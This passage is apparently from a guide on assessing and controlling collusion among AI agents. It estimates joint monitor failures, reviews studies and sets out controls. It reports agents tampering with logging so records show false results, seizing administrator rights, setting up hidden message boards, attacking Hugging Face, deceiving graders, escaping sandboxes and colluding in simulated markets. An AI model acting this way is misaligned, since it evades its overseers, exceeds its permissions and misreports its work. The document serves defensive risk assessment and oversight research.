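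Storing records separately is not enough if they are false when they arrive. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL" and then waits. The recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no wait. The agent had interfered with the software that carried out its commands, so the recording system stored a false result. To catch this, the company needs a second record from a system the agent does not control, such as the network or the service the agent contacted. If the reviewer's log shows an hour-long security test but the test server was idle, the company has evidence of tampering, even if it doesn't yet know what happened.

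It also helps to copy evidence early. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a week after agents had again obtained administrator rights over the server. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed old messages but cannot rule it out. Crashes also destroyed evidence, because an agent's recent history was erased whenever its environment crashed and reset. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. Copying each action to the outside store as it happened, with the exact time and the agent's identity, would have preserved that history and spared the investigators most of the work of establishing dates and authors.

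## Turning the findings into an estimate

The software company now has to combine its map, test results and records into a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. One threat on its list is that a coder submits a change that the company's rules forbid, and both the reviewer and the monitor let it through. In this example, the monitor inspects the changes as well as the logs. All the company's figures are illustrative, and a real assessor would replace them with its own.

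### Two checks that each miss 10%

Suppose the company plants 200 forbidden changes, and the reviewer and the monitor each miss 20 of them, or 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the monitor will also miss 10% of the 20 changes that got past the reviewer. Both will therefore miss two of the 200 changes, or 1% (0.10 × 0.10).

The two checks may find the same changes hard, however. A correlation of 0 means that their misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same changes. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation, both checks miss a share of

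p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so both checks miss 11 of the 200 changes instead of two. At a correlation of 1 they both miss all 20, and the company gains nothing from the second check.

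The estimate so far includes correlated failure but not collusion. To include collusion, we assume a 2% chance that the reviewer and the monitor both cooperate with the coder, in which case the forbidden change always gets through. In the other 98% of cases, it gets through only if both miss it by mistake. If J is the share of those cases in which both miss it, the total probability that the change gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × J.

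| | No cooperation | 2% chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 1.0% | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 3.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.055 = 7.4% |

With these inputs, the correlation matters most. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds about 4.5 percentage points to the total, while the chance of cooperation adds about two. But each extra point in the chance of cooperation adds almost one point, so if that chance were 5%, it would matter more than the correlation.

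The reviewer might also cooperate while the monitor stays honest. In that case the monitor still catches 90% of the changes, so a further 5% chance of this raises the totals only to 3.4% and 7.6%. The company should therefore worry most about anything that could lead both the reviewer and the monitor to collude.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies measured the correlation between models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found correlations of 0.27 on hard programming problems and 0.53 on mathematics. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation was 0.39, with individual pairs of models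 ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The average rose to 0.46 when the models reasoned step by step.

The table shows what each correlation would mean for two checks that each miss 10%.

| Source and task | Correlation | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false statements | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Chen, programming problems | 0.27 | 3.4% |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.39 | 4.5% |
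| Chen, mathematics | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Chen, repeated answers from one model | 0.80 | 8.2% |

The last row suggests that a reviewer and a monitor running on the same model could be barely better than one check. That is probably too pessimistic for the example company, because its two agents have different instructions and see partly different material. None of these tasks is code review, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review. For a reviewer and a monitor that run on different models, a correlation of 0.4 is a reasonable starting point. Both checks would then miss 4.6% of forbidden changes by mistake, and with the 2% chance of cooperation the total missed would be 6.5%.

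Some published figures look like correlations but don't belong in the formula. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. This figure measures how often models agree once they have failed, not how often they fail together. A reviewer can only approve or reject a change, so two reviewers that both approve a bad change have made the same mistake by definition. Chen gives a second, higher correlation of 0.78 for mathematics, but it comes from a statistical model with a hidden scale behind the right and wrong answers. Using it in the formula would give 8.0% instead of 5.8%.

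Choosing a monitor from another developer may reduce shared errors only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families helped only a little. In one set of readings from the models' internal activations, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activations, this share was slightly higher across families.

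By the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the example company's joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, but they would go back up to 4.3% if the new monitor missed 15% of forbidden changes instead of 10%. Kohli's three most correlated pairs also came from different developers, so choosing a different developer doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The company would do better to run both checks on its own planted changes and count the joint misses. With 200 changes, this would still give only a rough estimate, since 11 joint misses are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%.

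A third check may add less than the company expects. Suppose it also misses 10% of forbidden changes and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. All three checks could then miss anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of forbidden changes, depending on how their mistakes overlap. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine the figure. If one forbidden change in 19 is so well disguised that every check misses it, and each check independently misses 5% of the rest, the correlations are exactly 0.5 and all three checks miss 5.3%, only 0.2 percentage points less than two checks would. Chen found such shared failures in programming tests, where all 18 models failed the same five of 63 problems.

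Checks with correlated mistakes can still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program many times, then ran a million test cases on the 48 versions that passed a first screen. Two or more versions failed on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Yet taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. The example company might reduce shared mistakes by stating more clearly which changes it forbids.

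### What 300 clean trials can support

The 2% chance of cooperation is the hardest input to justify, because nobody has measured it for this team. Suppose the company runs 300 trials and sees no collusion. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound. If the company accepted this bound, it could replace the 2% with at most 1%, and the total in the 0.4 case would fall from 6.5% to at most 5.6%.

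The bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. The 2% is the chance of cooperation once a coder has submitted a forbidden change, so only trials with such a change count. The agents also need their usual channels and enough time to use them. If all 300 trials repeat the same task, the company learns little about how the agents behave on other tasks.

The mix of tasks matters because failures cluster, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found in language models' answers to mathematics problems. At OpenAI, the agents' messages were mostly about tasks that no model had solved. Suppose that 2% of the company's tasks are impossible, and that the agents collude on 30% of those and never on the rest. The overall rate of collusion is then 0.6%, and 300 randomly chosen tasks would still produce no collusion about 16% of the time. With 300 impossible tasks, the company would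 expect about 90 cases. The company should therefore test the situations in which it most expects collusion and then weight the results by how often those situations occur.

Direct testing is impractical for confirming very low rates of collusion. To show that collusion occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials with no collusion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly addresses this problem. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that likelihood is tiny, and then projects the highest likelihood among a much larger set of prompts. The forecasts depend on which prompts the tester starts with, and an assessor would still have to check that the method works for groups of agents.

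### From one run to 20,000

If an agent would open an unauthorised channel in one run in 10,000, the chance that this happens at least once in 20,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A test of 300 runs would find nothing 97% of the time, so the company could see no unauthorised channels in testing and still be likely to face one in use.

A probability can also sound more or less alarming depending on the event it describes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the same harm can be improbable in one interaction and probable over a year. In the example, a forbidden change has a 6.5% chance of getting through. If the coders submit ten such changes a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 49%. The company should give the period and the number of attempts with every probability.

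The 86% is calculated on the assumption that runs are separate, which stops being true once agents can join an existing channel. If runs were separate, the company would expect two of the 20,000 agents to open a channel, and ten or more would do so in fewer than one in 20,000 such batches. But if a single channel attracts 6% of the agents, it will have 1,200 users, and the expected number of agents involved rises from two to about 1,040 (0.86 × 1,200).

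OpenAI's main message board grew in this way, and joining it also changed what agents did next. METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. An assessor who multiplied 533 separate, small probabilities would have put the chance of so many joining at practically zero.

The rate can also change over time. OpenAI trained the July agents while an earlier board existed, so figures from before that board would probably have understated how readily the agents would open another. Counting boards can also mislead, because an agent that finds an existing board doesn't need to open its own. The company should therefore treat all runs that can reach the same shared file or server as one group, and estimate both the chance that a channel opens and how far it would spread.

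### How bad, and how sure

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 paper, follows an older definition of risk as what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Suppose a forbidden change that gets through at the example company usually costs $10,000 to undo, but one in ten leaks customers' payment details and costs the company and its customers $2 million. With ten forbidden changes a year and a 6.5% chance that each gets through, the company would expect one leak about every 15 years and an average loss of about $136,000 a year.

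This estimate treats accidental and deliberate failures as equally harmful, but colluding agents may intend a harmful change. If every change that gets through by collusion causes a leak, the chance of a leak per forbidden change is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.046 × 0.10, or about 2.5%. At that rate, there is a leak about every four years, and the average loss is about $494,000 a year. Ordinary mistakes still account for about 70% of the forbidden changes that get through, but collusion accounts for more than 80% of the leaks. An assessor who ranks the inputs only by how often the checks fail would therefore give collusion too little weight.

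The same average can also describe different patterns of leaks. If the agents decide afresh each time whether to cooperate, the leaks will be spread over many years. If they cooperate either all year or not at all, each year has a 2% chance of ten leaks.

A single number also hides how little the company knows. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range of probabilities and stating how strong the knowledge behind it is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which Lohn calls "Belief", and at most four in six, which he calls "Plausibility", because the three unseen sides could all have stars. He attributes the gap between the two to ignorance, which a single estimate such as one in three would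 not show.

The company can treat its trials in the same way. Suppose it thinks they cover 80% of the situations its agents will meet. In those situations, the rate of cooperation is at most about 1%. In the other 20% it has no evidence, so the rate could be anything up to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 21% (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2). Few people would expect it to be near the upper end, but the trials don't rule that out.

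The sensitivity table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their baseline values, which are a miss rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.4 and a 2% chance of cooperation. The range for the miss rate covers values consistent with 20 misses in 200, and the range for the correlation comes from the studies of different models.

| Input | Range | Chance that a forbidden change gets through |
|---|---|---|
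| Miss rate of each check | 6% to 15% | 4.6% to 9.2% |
| Correlation | 0.25 to 0.60 | 5.2% to 8.3% |
| Chance that both checks cooperate | 0 to 21% | 4.6% to 24.4% |
| All three together | As above | 1.8% to 28.6% |

Cooperation now has by far the largest effect, mainly because of the situations the company hasn't tested. If the company could trust its 300 trials to represent all real use, the range in the third row would narrow to 4.6% to 5.6%, and the miss rate would matter most. The inputs may also change together. For example, putting the reviewer and the monitor on the same model would probably raise the correlation, and might also make the two agents more likely to cooperate.

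### False precision

An estimate made by multiplying guesses is still a guess, though its decimals can make it look precise. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants, assumes that they can list the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considers the method a poor fit for AI without major changes, and suggests using broad bands of risk and writing down the assumptions. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) offers a method for calculating the risk that remains after controls, but leaves systems with several agents to future work because their controls overlap.

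*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay on LessWrong, defends numerical risk estimates using the example of nuclear safety. The first large probabilistic study of reactors appeared in 1975, and the American regulator partly rejected it four years later. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events. Because the study made its assumptions explicit, critics could also correct specific ones.

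A commenter on the essay doubted that adding up many narrow estimates beats asking experts directly about the total. Experts who agree on every step but disagree about the result must disagree about the model, and a calculation with one fixed model hides that disagreement. The writers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a model shows where the risk comes from. They conceded that their model treats all its inputs as independent. That is a serious weakness for collusion, where the main concern is that the agents' actions may depend on each other. The company would do well to ask a few engineers for their own overall estimate before showing them the calculation, and to look for a missing step if the two differ widely.

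*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more strongly to using numerical estimates, but in the context of governments restricting people's freedom based on contested forecasts of human extinction. The essay accepts that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. The example company also has evidence that extinction forecasters lack, because it can plant forbidden changes and count the outcomes.

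A company that doesn't write down its numbers still relies on some, which is the best reply to the charge of false precision. A manager who feels safe because two checks each catch 90% is assuming a correlation of zero and no chance of cooperation, and would probably defend neither assumption if asked. Writing "about 2% to 29%" is more honest than writing "6.5%" or "low". The range is too wide to predict how many changes will get through, but it shows that the company's greatest uncertainty is whether the checks will cooperate.

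### A decision rule

The company should set its limit before it sees the estimate, or it will be tempted to choose one that the system already meets. Published limits for collusion are hard to find. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) declined to set one because the risk depends on people and society as well as on what a model can do. That makes a universal limit difficult to set, but a company can set one for its own system if it states the harm it wants to avoid.

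Suppose the example company will tolerate at most one leak of payment details in 20 years. If the upper end of its estimate is below that limit, it lets the team work on payment code. Otherwise it keeps the team away from that code. If the lower end is above the limit, the team stays away until the company has changed the system. If the limit falls inside the range, the team stays away while the company works on the input that contributes most to the uncertainty. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that using the upper end deliberately overstates the risk as a precaution, which makes sense here because customers would bear much of the harm.

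Assuming every collusive change causes a leak, the company's estimate ranges from one leak in about 56 years to about two a year. The limit falls within that range, so the team has to stay away from payment code for now. More trials of the same kind would hardly lower the upper end, because they would add no evidence about the untested 20% of situations. Even if the company could test every situation, and the miss rates and correlation stayed at 10% and 0.4, it would need about 7,500 clean trials to show that the chance of cooperation is below the roughly 0.04% needed to meet the limit. It would probably be cheaper to reduce the chance of a leak when both checks fail.

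## Choosing controls and checking that they hold

The software company can make a leak less likely even if it never learns how often its agents collude. Suppose it puts customers' payment details behind a small program that refuses unusual requests from newly released code until an engineer approves them. The program works the same way whether the reviewer and the monitor missed the forbidden change or helped to hide it. The upper end of the company's estimate is about 2.2 leaks a year. If the program stops 98% of them, about one leak gets through every 23 years, which meets the company's limit of one every 20 years.

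This control also takes fewer trials to test. The program can let through at most about 2.3% of leaks, and about 130 planted attempts without a failure would support that limit, compared with 7,500 clean trials when testing for cooperation. The figure holds only for the kinds of attempt the company plants, and capable agents may look for a kind that nobody planted, so the company still has reason to make collusion harder.

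### Powerful roles and shared files

In the hospital tests, the most successful coalitions included the agent that controlled supplies. Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter access limits or independent checks for such agents, though they did not test either. At the software company, the planner has similar power because it decides which tasks an engineer sees. A program could instead label every task that touches customers' records as sensitive, whatever the planner writes. But if this raised the number of sensitive tasks from 10 a week to 40, at 15 minutes each, the engineer would spend 10 hours a week reviewing them instead of two and a half, and might start approving them without reading carefully.

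Removing shared state takes away a place where agents can leave messages. The company could give each coder its own build cache, which would close the 20 one-way channels through the common cache, but the coders would then repeat each other's work. Keeping a common cache that only a trusted program can write to would avoid most of that repetition. *Sticky Collusion* offers some support for a thorough clean-up, since wiping the agents' memory ended their collusion, while leaving part of it often did not. The control fails if the agents can still leave text in some other service.

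### Checking claims against records

A coder's comment that a test always passes can mislead the reviewer only if the reviewer believes it. Nakamura and colleagues tested a remedy for false claims in their meeting experiment, where several agents lied about when another agent was available. Other agents accepted the lie in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when the researchers showed every agent an unalterable record of the true availability. The liars sent about as many messages as before, so the record probably caused the drop.

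Zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The record was also already in the text the agents were reading, and an agent that has to look it up may not do so. More importantly, a record helps an honest reviewer but not one that is colluding with the coder. To cover both cases, the company could have a program block any approval that lacks a matching entry from the test server.

In Nakamura and colleagues' other test, two agents in the software-task setting had a private channel and instructions to maximise their joint score. An auditor running on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the channel and posted any joint plans where the whole team could see them. Over 40 versions of the problem, each run with and without the auditor, the average coalition advantage was 3.80 without it and 0.42 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the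 audit helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The researchers knew where the private channel was, which an operator often won't. Their auditor was also told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even a harmless one such as two teammates agreeing not to duplicate each other's work. The result measures the coalition's advantage, so it doesn't show how much useful planning the audit discouraged.

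### Written rules and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared forbidding collusion in the agents' instructions with enforcing penalties for it. The agents competed in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products. They could not exchange messages, but they saw the results of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes. They could collude by each leaving one product to the other.

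The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions included a fixed text forbidding it. In the third, an outside program checked how far the firms had divided the market. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in serious cases suspended a firm. Firms could regain good standing. The agents read a notice of their current status each round, but the program never changed their decisions.

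The idea is to make collusion unprofitable. If p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, the penalty deters a profit-seeking agent when

pS ≥ Δπ.

If a firm earns 10 per round by colluding and 6 by competing, the extra profit is 4. With a 25% chance of a penalty each round, the penalty has to be at least 16 to offset that. The probability and the profit have to cover the same period. If the 25% is the chance over five rounds, collusion earns an extra 20 and the penalty has to be at least 80.

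| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and two firms running on GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models. It worked mostly by correcting the agents, since the program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued nearly five fines per run.

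The score measures only how far the firms divide the products, so two firms that each made half of both products but kept output low would score zero while their customers overpaid. The enforcement program also monitored two of the measures that make up the score, and agents may learn to satisfy those measures without competing. The lower profits suggest that some of the improvement was real, although fines reduce profits too. How much the penalties mattered is also unclear, because only the agents under enforcement received a fresh notice every round. A regime with notices but no fines would help separate the effect of the penalties from that of the notices.

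These results apply most directly to the company's pricing agent. The company can't fine a competitor's agent, but a marketplace that hosts both sellers could. On the company's own team, the coders and the reviewer have no profits to lose, so a penalty works only if it lowers a score they were trained or told to care about, or takes away access they need. Agents that expect to fail anyway, like the volunteers on OpenAI's message board, have little to lose. A penalty can also backfire, as it did when agents on the board expected the grader to disqualify them and tried to deceive it.

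The failure of the written ban generalizes more easily. It is a reason not to count an instruction as a control until someone has tested it. Instructions can still help. OpenAI saw a hundredfold drop in attacks with ChatGPT's instructions and software, and the instructions may account for part of that drop, but OpenAI did not report how much.

### What works against human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* looks for AI versions of the measures that authorities use against human colluders. It sorts these measures into five groups.

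| Measure for people | Version for AI agents | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower scores, fewer tools or exclusion | A developer can copy or reset a punished agent |
| Leniency for the first to confess | The first agent to report keeps its reward | Agents may report falsely, or not know that they are colluding |
| Audits | Full logs and random checks | Similar models may act alike without colluding |
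| Market design | Limited messages, separate information and changing partners | Legitimate teamwork suffers too |
| Independent oversight | Separate teams tune the agents and set the limits on collusion | There are too many interactions for people to review |

Leniency for cartel members who confess can be powerful, because each member has to worry that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, the company MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Similarly, the operator of an AI team could let an agent that reports a forbidden request keep the score it would have earned by going along with it. This would give agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, none of which alerted a person, a reason to report. But if the reward for reporting is too large, agents could take turns colluding and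 reporting each other.

The paper runs no experiments of its own, and some of its evidence comes from simpler programs. For example, it cites Chica and colleagues, who found that collusion between Q-learning programs fell towards zero as the penalty for high prices rose. The measures can also undermine each other. Changing the agents' names makes it harder for them to form lasting partnerships, but it can also make it harder for investigators to tell who did what. The company can avoid this by changing only the names that agents see and keeping their real identities in its own records.

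### Different models can make the same mistakes

Using models from different developers may remove some common causes of collusion, such as shared training habits or how easily copies understand each other. Drexler's case for varied systems depends partly on this. But variety didn't help in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market. With no rules, the average score was 3.22 for the three mixed pairs and 2.98 for the three same-model pairs. Both kinds of pair had the same opportunity to divide the market and could notice it without a shared background.

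Using models from different developers may also leave accidental errors unchanged, since the models can learn from similar data and struggle with the same ambiguous rules. Suppose the company switches its monitor to another developer's model. The chance that the reviewer and the monitor both cooperate with a coder falls from 2% to 1%, but the correlation between their mistakes stays at 0.4. The two checks still miss 4.6% of forbidden changes by accident, so the share that gets through falls only from 6.5% to 5.6%. The chance of a leak falls proportionally more, from 2.5% to 1.5%, because collusive changes do more harm. To reduce the accidental misses, the company needs clearer rules or a different kind of check, such as a program or a person.

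Giving agents different information can also make their work worse. In Anthropic's experiment with divided facts, groups of agents usually chose wrongly with most models. Groups running Mythos 5 did much better, so a company using that model would lose less useful work, but its agents would also find it easier to get around the division.

### Training agents to stop

Much of the trouble at OpenAI began with agents that could not finish their tasks and kept trying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials or when other agents try to persuade them otherwise.

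The software company buys its models, so it can't change their training, but it can let agents report that a task is impossible without losing points. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tasks are impossible and the agents collude on 60 of those. If they use this option on 90% of the impossible tasks, and this prevents 90% of the collusion, the company avoids 54 cases. But if they also give up on 3% of the 9,800 solvable tasks, the company loses 294 pieces of work. It should check a sample of the abandoned tasks to see whether they were impossible. The agents on the German wiki colluded on solvable tasks, and this option does nothing to prevent that.

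OpenAI also changed its infrastructure. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits, and is isolating, restricting or replacing services such as the package server. It is building tools to halt tests quickly and using its own models to look for weaknesses in its defences. The aim is to force agents to defeat several independent controls at once. To make these changes, the company paused some training for two weeks and didn't restart a large training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

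The best evidence on the effect of the new training comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed targets nearby that an agent could attack instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives 48% for Sol and zero for Astra.

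That is a large improvement, but it's hard to say which remedy caused it, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways and some of the alignment work predates the incident. A test modelled on a known failure may also make a model look safer than it is if its developers had that failure in mind. However, OpenAI reports that in separate work on long-running models, progress on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. More importantly for anyone assessing collusion, the test measures attacks on infrastructure, not whether agents would leave each other notes.

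OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the difference may come from Astra writing fewer incriminating things rather than behaving better.

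OpenAI's network changes are harder to judge from outside. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a reason to change the agents' training as well as their surroundings.

### How much teamwork to give up

Most of these controls also interfere with useful work. OpenAI says communication between agents isn't a problem in itself, and it continues to train models to work together. It also warns Astra's users that safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks.

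A company can often restrict what agents tell each other without silencing them. Reid and colleagues suggest structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing freely. For example, a coder could tell the reviewer which files it changed and which requirement the change meets, but could not add advice about the tests. Two agents trying to collude might still find a way to do so through the permitted fields, so the company should measure what it gains and loses from the restriction.

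Suppose the reviewer receives 200 flawed changes from a coder, with both agents instructed to collude, and 200 sound changes under normal instructions.

| What the coder can tell the reviewer | Flawed changes approved | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Free comments | 90 | 10 |
| Set fields only | 35 | 14 |
| Nothing beyond the code | 20 | 30 |

Switching to fixed fields prevents 55 bad approvals but adds four wrong rejections. Then removing the fields prevents another 15 bad approvals but adds 16 more wrong rejections. The second step may be worthwhile for payment code, where one flaw can cost $2 million, but not for an internal tool that only a few employees use.

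### Why closing a channel is not enough

OpenAI's July rebuild shows that a repair can pass an obvious check and still fail. On July 6, nearly 12 hours after the new package server started, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The hacking tests did not resume until the next day, so low activity on the server was little evidence that the repair worked, though someone checking at that point could reasonably have concluded that it did. About 35 hours after the failed attempts, agents reached the internet again, and a new message board appeared that afternoon.

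OpenAI had blocked particular routes, but the agents still had a reason to communicate and a server they could all reach. It is better to test whether information can get from one agent to another by any route. The software company could give one coder a random word, tell a second coder that it needs the word, and instruct both to try to transfer it. The test should run in a sealed copy of the company's system and last as long as a real project. If the second coder receives the word, the company's repair has left a channel open.

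The company should also run the same test before the repair. If the word arrived in 40 of 50 runs before the repair and none of 50 after, the repair clearly helped, though the true rate after it could still be as high as 6%. A second set of runs should leave out the instruction to communicate and include impossible tasks.

A good test result applies only to the system as tested. OpenAI points out that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together create a security gap. A company running agents should repeat the test whenever it changes a model, a permission or a service that the agents share.

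## Reviewing a finished assessment

The software company's assessment now goes to a manager, who has to decide whether the team may work on payment code. The manager can't repeat the tests, but can check whether the assessor did the necessary work and whether the conclusion follows from it.

### What a complete assessment contains

| Part | What the manager should find | A reason to send it back |
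|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | A coalition, a channel, a control and a harm in each | "Agents may collude" |
| Channel map | Every shared file, cache, login and outside service, with its writers and readers | Only messaging tools appear on it |
| Evidence on motive | Common models, graders and obstacles, and what the developer disclosed about training | "The agents have no reason to collude" |
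| Test results | Counts from control, unprompted and prompted runs of the agents together | A rate without the number of trials |
| Estimates | A range, the period it covers and the assumptions behind it | A single figure |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place, and who accepted it | "Fully mitigated" |
| Events that reopen it | Specific changes, and a person who watches for each | A yearly review and nothing else |

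A quick check is to pick one threat statement and follow it through the document. Suppose the threat is that a coder agent and a reviewer agent could use comments to get a flaw approved. The channel map should include comments, a test should have run those two agents with comments available, and the estimate should use the count from that test. Without such a test, the estimate is a guess, which may be acceptable as long as the assessor labels it as one.

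The assessment should also state the conditions under which its estimate of the residual risk holds. The company's upper estimate of one leak in about 23 years holds only while the program guarding the payment details stops 98% of leaks. If an engineer loosened the program to speed up releases and it stopped only 90%, the estimate would be one leak every four or five years.

Assessors should reopen the assessment when a new model is introduced, because it may be more or less likely to collude than the old one, and when a new shared service is added, because the channel map is then out of date. They should also reopen it after an unexplained outage, since the agents' own traffic brought down OpenAI's package server on July 4, four days before the main message board appeared.

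### What published assessments say about collusion

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. By definition, then, the threat involves cooperation between agents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.

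The evidence includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives examples such as escaping a sandbox, gaining extra permissions, inventing results and covering tracks. A single agent can do any of these, so the examples are better evidence of misbehaviour than of collusion. On monitors, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company, found some that were trivial to jailbreak. An agent could therefore trick a monitor, but this doesn't show whether a monitor would willingly help an agent.

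Anthropic used Claude models to grade and monitor Claude Opus 4.6 during training and testing. Those models could in principle have hidden evidence of its misbehaviour, but Anthropic considered this unlikely in its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose without relying on a model's scores. They found that the models had missed little of importance, and they saw no sign of deliberate tampering. In a few small tests, Anthropic gave a model acting as a monitor the chance to overlook misbehaviour by another instance of itself, and saw nothing concerning. When models graded work identified as their own, Opus 4.6 showed effectively no favouritism and the older Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount.

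The human review is the strongest of this evidence because it doesn't depend on another model's honesty. But Anthropic's staff read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. The tests of the monitor relied largely on grades from Opus 4.5, which might overlook the same things as the monitor. And a model that doesn't favour its own work might still cover for a copy of itself.

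Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 probably can't send complex plans to other instances in hidden messages. This is partly because it expects that the model doesn't generally write in coded language, though it says it has no direct evidence for this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need hidden messages, because they wrote their plans in readable text where nobody was looking.

Anthropic's later reports are less specific. Anthropic put the overall risk from a later model, Mythos Preview, at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, according to the LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Its case on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims, none of which mentions collusion. The closest are that models probably lack strong covert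 capabilities and that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which relies on one Claude model being honest about others.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise the reasoning but not check the evidence behind it.

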